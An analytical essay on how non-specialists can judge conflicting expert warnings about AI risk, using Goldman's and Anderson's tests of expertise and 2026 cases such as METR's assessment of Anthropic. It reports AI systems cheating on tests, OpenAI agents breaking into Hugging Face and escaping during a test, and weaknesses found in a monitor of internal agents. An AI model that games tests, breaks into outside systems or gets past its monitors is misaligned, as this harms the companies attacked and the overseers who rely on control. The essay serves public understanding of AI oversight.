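Cheating on tests is an early step in the argument that AI could kill everyone. Someone who predicted such cheating deserves more attention when they discuss how training goes wrong. The later steps, in which a system evades every safeguard and takes control, remain untested.

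Humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence either. The median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. If the risk is the same every year, the experts' figure implies a 99.7 percent chance of surviving the first four years, and the superforecasters' figure implies a 99.95 percent chance. Surviving those years therefore favours the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.003. Bolder forecasts are easier to test, although nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred. If someone gives a 50 percent chance of extinction within three years and humanity survives, the ratio against them is about 2, compared with someone who thought the risk negligible.

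In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term questions, so events in the next few years will probably do little to show which group is right about extinction. Few participants changed their minds about the long term, although they could earn money by persuading each other.

A listener also can't settle the dispute by trusting the people with the best short-term record. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the more accurate forecasters were not concentrated on one side. Good short-term forecasters may still be better at long-term forecasting, but nobody will know until the long-term questions have answers.

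Even a good record of predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predictions about existential risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such predictions, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters can get better at predicting benchmark scores by checking many predictions against the results, but they can't do this for human extinction.

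The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions that end in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One 2030 question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the specialists 9 percent.

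## How can a non-specialist weigh conflicting warnings?

A legislator who has to vote on AI in 2026 can't wait until 2030 or 2050 to see whose forecasts come true. She hears Hinton say that machines may take over and LeCun say that people exaggerate the danger, and she doesn't know enough about neural networks to judge between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice like her can have good reasons to trust one expert more than another.

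Goldman argues that a non-specialist can find evidence about which experts to trust, though some philosophers have thought she can only trust them blindly. He compares her to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. For experts, he lists five kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead: the arguments they exchange, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, their interests and biases, and their past record.

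### Arguments, credentials, interests and records

A novice can seldom check the premises of an expert's argument, but she can watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, Goldman takes this as some sign that the first knows more, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating. In June 2023 Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The share of the audience who agreed that it does fell from 67 percent before the debate to 64 percent afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because opinion had moved their way, but a three-point shift in one audience is hardly evidence about AI.

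Appraisals such as degrees, prizes and jobs show that established members of a field think someone has mastered its methods, so this evidence is no more reliable than the field itself. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials in machine learning are better evidence of expertise, since the field's prizewinners built things that work, but they didn't win their prizes for forecasts about society.

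A non-specialist can often discover an expert's interests more easily than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more dangerous, because a novice who asks other members for a second opinion will hear the same bias again. For example, researchers competing for money may all exaggerate their findings to outsiders. AI safety and the study of AI's social harms are both small enough fields for their members to share a bias in this way.

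Goldman suggests that an expert's past record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Novices can use it because a statement that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Non-specialists can check claims about what next year's models can do in the same way, but they can't check claims about extinction in time for the answer to be useful. Goldman adds that experts with a proven record can vouch for others, though this helps only on the subject where they proved themselves.

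### Ten voices or one

Agreement seems the simplest of the five to use, because a novice can count. But suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. Goldman shows that their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is. If expert X already believes a claim, a second expert Y who also believes it adds evidence only if

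P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) > P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

Y must have had some chance of noticing a mistake that X missed. Y could have done a separate experiment, or looked for a flaw in X's reasons and found none.

Suppose an expert who judges alone will endorse a warning with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten experts who all judge alone and all endorse it have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Ten who repeat a single source are worth 2. Most real groups are somewhere in between. If each of the other nine copies the first expert with probability *c* and otherwise judges alone, the combined ratio is

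2 × [(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.6) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3)]⁹.

The last column of the table is for a listener who thought the warning had a 1 percent chance of being true before hearing any of them.

| How often the other nine copy the first | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,024 | 91% |
| Half the time | 13 | 12% |
| Nine times in ten | 2.7 | 3% |
| Always | 2 | 2% |

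Copying only half the time destroys nearly all of the extra evidence, so counting signatures can be misleading. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171. If each were independent and had a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be a number with 353 digits, which is more certainty than anyone should have about the future. But the signers all read the same text, many must have known that colleagues had signed, and they had read many of the same papers. Goldman points out that even experts who never influence each other directly have often learned from the same third person.

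Counting separate bodies of evidence makes more sense than counting names. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can each check the letter's claim that companies may be close to automating AI research against their own company's unreleased models. That gives roughly four sources, worth at most 2⁴ = 16 at the same rate, and somewhat less because the companies train their models in similar ways. Most of the 31,810 people who signed the pause letter in 2023 had no access to such models, so their number is very little evidence of what AI can do. It is better evidence of how many people wanted a pause, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much where they got the idea.

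The same treatment applies to critics of AI hype. Gebru and Bender often write together, and ten columns quoting their essay on the summer's mathematics are not ten independent examinations of the mathematics.

The philosopher David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent experts can fail when the listener doesn't know how good the first expert is. If a hundred security engineers defer to one colleague because they have worked with her for years, their deference is good evidence that she knows her job, which it would not be if they deferred to her because she was famous.

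### Anderson's tests and the missing consensus

Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) offers tests for judging a speaker's expertise, honesty and responsibility. Anyone with a high school education and access to the Web can apply them.

She ranks people's expertise in eight steps, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. The weight they deserve rises most steeply once they regularly publish research in the field. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all on the top step in machine learning, so the ranking doesn't help a reader choose between them. It is more useful when someone speaks outside their own field. Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics, is on the third step when he forecasts unemployment, along with every other scientist from outside economics.

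Conflicts of interest, selective statistics and repeated misrepresentation of opponents all count against a speaker's honesty. Anderson judges responsibility by whether speakers answer to other people who know the subject. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to the whale, and the denier repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

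That test works on AI too. Marcus complained that the alarmed researchers he was criticising had never explained how a machine would get from a motive to killing everyone. Those researchers could point to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Critics are still engaging with the other side if they then say which step is implausible and why, but not if they keep saying that nobody has ever described the steps. An alarmed researcher who repeats "10 percent" without responding to objections to the scenario isn't engaging either.

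Anderson also distrusts people who avoid peer review or refuse to share data "for no good reason". AI companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites and keep some of the most important evidence secret. Their stated reason is that details of how they train models would help competitors and could help criminals, but a novice can't tell how often that is the real reason.

A larger difficulty is that Anderson's method depends on a consensus. Her example is climate change, where a survey of published papers found that 75 percent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. She writes that laypeople should accept such a consensus despite a few dissenters, but that before there is one, "the best course for laypersons is to suspend judgment".

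AI researchers have no consensus about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, about half put the chance at 10 percent or more. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired and about a hundred experts helped write, recorded wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. A layperson who followed Anderson strictly would therefore have no opinion about extinction, the most important question.

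But if someone suspends judgement because they can't choose between estimates from under 1 percent to 50 percent, they still have no grounds for acting as if the risk were zero. Similarly, a legislature that waits for a consensus has chosen to leave things as they are, because doing nothing is one of the options, as Price points out.

It also helps to look for smaller claims that both sides accept. Gebru and Amodei disagree about a lot, but both accept that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A layperson can accept that too, and suspend judgement about what such agents will be able to do in 2028.

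### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside checking reduces how much a listener has to take on trust. If a company releases a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, nobody has to rely on the company's honesty. Most claims about AI can't be checked as conclusively, and the next best thing is often the judgment of an outsider who has seen the evidence.

The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They conducted about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa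 (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

| How METR measured the change | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
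|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that included other companies' models | 1.4 times |

The team guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. By that estimate, if the speed had doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Bot Mutiny adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the later one look faster than it was.

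In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa sensibly warns against comparing this estimate with METR's figure, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. But a journalist who had interviewed only employees could easily have reported the 12-fold estimate.

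Readers can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material included key measurements, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR was allowed to say where a redaction mattered, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

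Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. It has an interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic, but it has criticised the company anyway. In May, METR said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

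The public version of that August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version was less sure, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators, a figure that a company trying to advertise the power of its models would have rounded up to 2.

Summaries of the finding tend to drop its qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks. A novice who saw only that summary would have accepted, on METR's authority, a broader claim than METR had made.

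### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Outside evaluation can be much weaker than this. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. Both arrangements could be called an "independent evaluation", so it helps to find out who controlled the final text.

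In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised evaluators access like an employee's and said that they need expertise and independence and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment by 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, replied that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI and so has some reason to want them to feel safe.

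An evaluator still depends on its host company, which decides what the evaluator can examine. Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and halfway through METR's stay the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had reached no conclusion on this by then, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

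Employees can report things that no evaluator thought to ask about, but only if they can do so safely. *A Right to Warn* asked companies to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after those channels fail. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their managers. It covers staff whose job is to deal with such risks, so an engineer in another department may have less protection. It was also not written for people who post their warnings on X, as Coxon did.

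One advantage of a confidential report over a famous resignation is that the person making it gains no audience. But nobody can examine the record or motives of an anonymous source. Evaluators such as METR could help, because if an employee tells them which log to read, they can read it themselves instead of relying on the employee's character.

### Whom the public believes

Few people will read a METR report, and many already distrust the people who build AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts surveyed. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that year that Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of scientists in general, mainly because they doubted that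 AI scientists were prudent. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, people had more confidence in universities than in companies or governments to develop and use AI in the public interest.

These surveys suggest that an impact scholar or a university computer scientist is more likely to be believed than Amodei. But most of their questions were about who would handle AI well, not who would describe it truthfully. Someone could think OpenAI is reckless and still believe it when it admits that its agents have attacked another company.

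Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei called the public's dislike of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in August 2026. He thought people suspected companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", and that being honest about the risks would not harm a company's credibility. A month later, many people seem to have believed the warnings, whatever they thought of the industry. A Politico poll in mid-September found that nearly two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The poll followed Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and endorsements from several rival companies, all within days, so it can't show which messenger persuaded them.

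In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported an experiment in which they gave students identical articles and changed only the named source. They attributed one article, about whether anyone could build an atomic submarine, to Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Across four topics, a net 23 percent of opinions moved towards the article's position when the source seemed trustworthy, compared with 7 percent when it didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because the students had stopped connecting the argument with its source.

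If AI warnings work in the same way, a listener who carefully discounts something Huang or Amodei says in September may partly believe it by October. Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning, randomly attributed to Amodei, Coxon, Gebru or an economist, and asking for their opinions of it that day and a month later.

### Marcus's answer

On 15 September 2026, the BBC played clips of Altman, Huang and Senator Bernie Sanders to Marcus. The next day, Marcus wrote in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) that none of the three "should be taken at their word". He thought that Altman and Huang wanted to reassure people and that Sanders wanted to terrify them.

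Marcus gave reasons that a reader can check. Altman had told an interviewer three years earlier that people shouldn't trust him. Huang said that companies would hold products back until they were safe, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When Sanders called AI probably more dangerous than nuclear weapons, Marcus replied that estimates of hundreds of millions of deaths in a nuclear war draw on real explosions and known numbers of warheads, while comparable claims about AI are speculation. He is right that the evidence for the two is very different. But he was also speculating when he said he was "pretty confident" that, after an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19, at least 85 percent of the planet would support closing or even bombing data centres.

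Marcus suggested listening instead to Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Republican and a Democratic senator who were trying to get the Senate to vote on AI regulation. Their 2023 framework includes licences from an independent oversight body. This is a reasonable answer to what should be done, and it has the advantage of support from two politicians who disagree about much else. But it leaves open how dangerous AI is, and the senators, who aren't specialists either, have to rely on others to judge that.

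### The September call, claim by claim

Amodei's call for a slowdown combines several claims, and the tests give different answers for each.

His claim that AI is speeding up AI development has the best support. He made it in September, and in November METR confirmed it for well-specified tasks after seeing evidence that would have been hard for him to fake. It is unclear how far the claim holds for other tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Since choosing what to test is a large part of research, a listener should accept that AI is helping Anthropic move faster but doubt any claim that it has replaced the company's researchers.

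He also claimed that companies can't reliably control their agents. The sources supporting this claim are unusually credible. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, is a separate company that could have contradicted OpenAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted to incidents that embarrassed them. Bot Mutiny reports that evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. All this is strong evidence that the safeguards of mid-2026 were imperfect, but not that the models of the time could have caused a catastrophe, a risk METR thought was low for Anthropic's models.

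Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months has much less support. METR's original measurements showed the length of the tasks that models could complete doubling every four months. At that rate, models would manage tasks about three to eight times as long by the end of that period. That is a large improvement, but we can't infer from it how many networks an attacker could hold once defenders reacted. That question is for computer-security specialists, and until several of them have studied it independently, a novice should treat the forecast as a serious possibility and give no weight to the exact dates. His figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage depends on both the forecast and the economics of disasters, so it deserves even less confidence.

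LeCun objected to Amodei's record. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a post in which he recalled that Amodei had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release openly in 2019, and added that "everyone should make fun of them now". OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full model for nine months and released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This is a fair reason to doubt Amodei's sense of timing, but it has no bearing on the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened.

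Amodei's proposals are easier to judge than his forecasts, because some would make sense even if he is wrong. Putting outside evaluators inside companies is cheap, and they are the people most likely to find out if the danger is imaginary. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed broader outside testing in an internal memo, which is slightly better evidence of his opinion than a public post would be. Huang proposed instead that companies wait until a product is safe before releasing it. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so delaying a release would not have stopped them.

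Agreeing to slow down is a bigger step, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of the interests Anthropic's competitors have in it. The investor Michael Burry called the whole push "self-serving". Slashdot quotes him arguing that there is nothing to slow down, because language models are not artificial general intelligence, and that the companies may be hiding a slowdown in their growth. Burry became famous for predicting the collapse of the American housing market, so he has a good record in finance, which covers his argument about growth. Investors could check that argument a month later against Anthropic's accounts, which showed revenue growing very fast. He has no such record in AI to support his argument about general intelligence, and an agent doesn't need general intelligence to break into a server.

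The last of Amodei's steps is an agreement that includes authoritarian states. President Trump objected that a slowdown would only benefit China. That depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are, whether their government also fears losing control of AI, and whether inspectors could detect a secret training run. Amodei and Huang know a good deal about how far behind the companies are, but a specialist in Chinese politics and someone who has verified arms treaties would be better guides to the other two questions.
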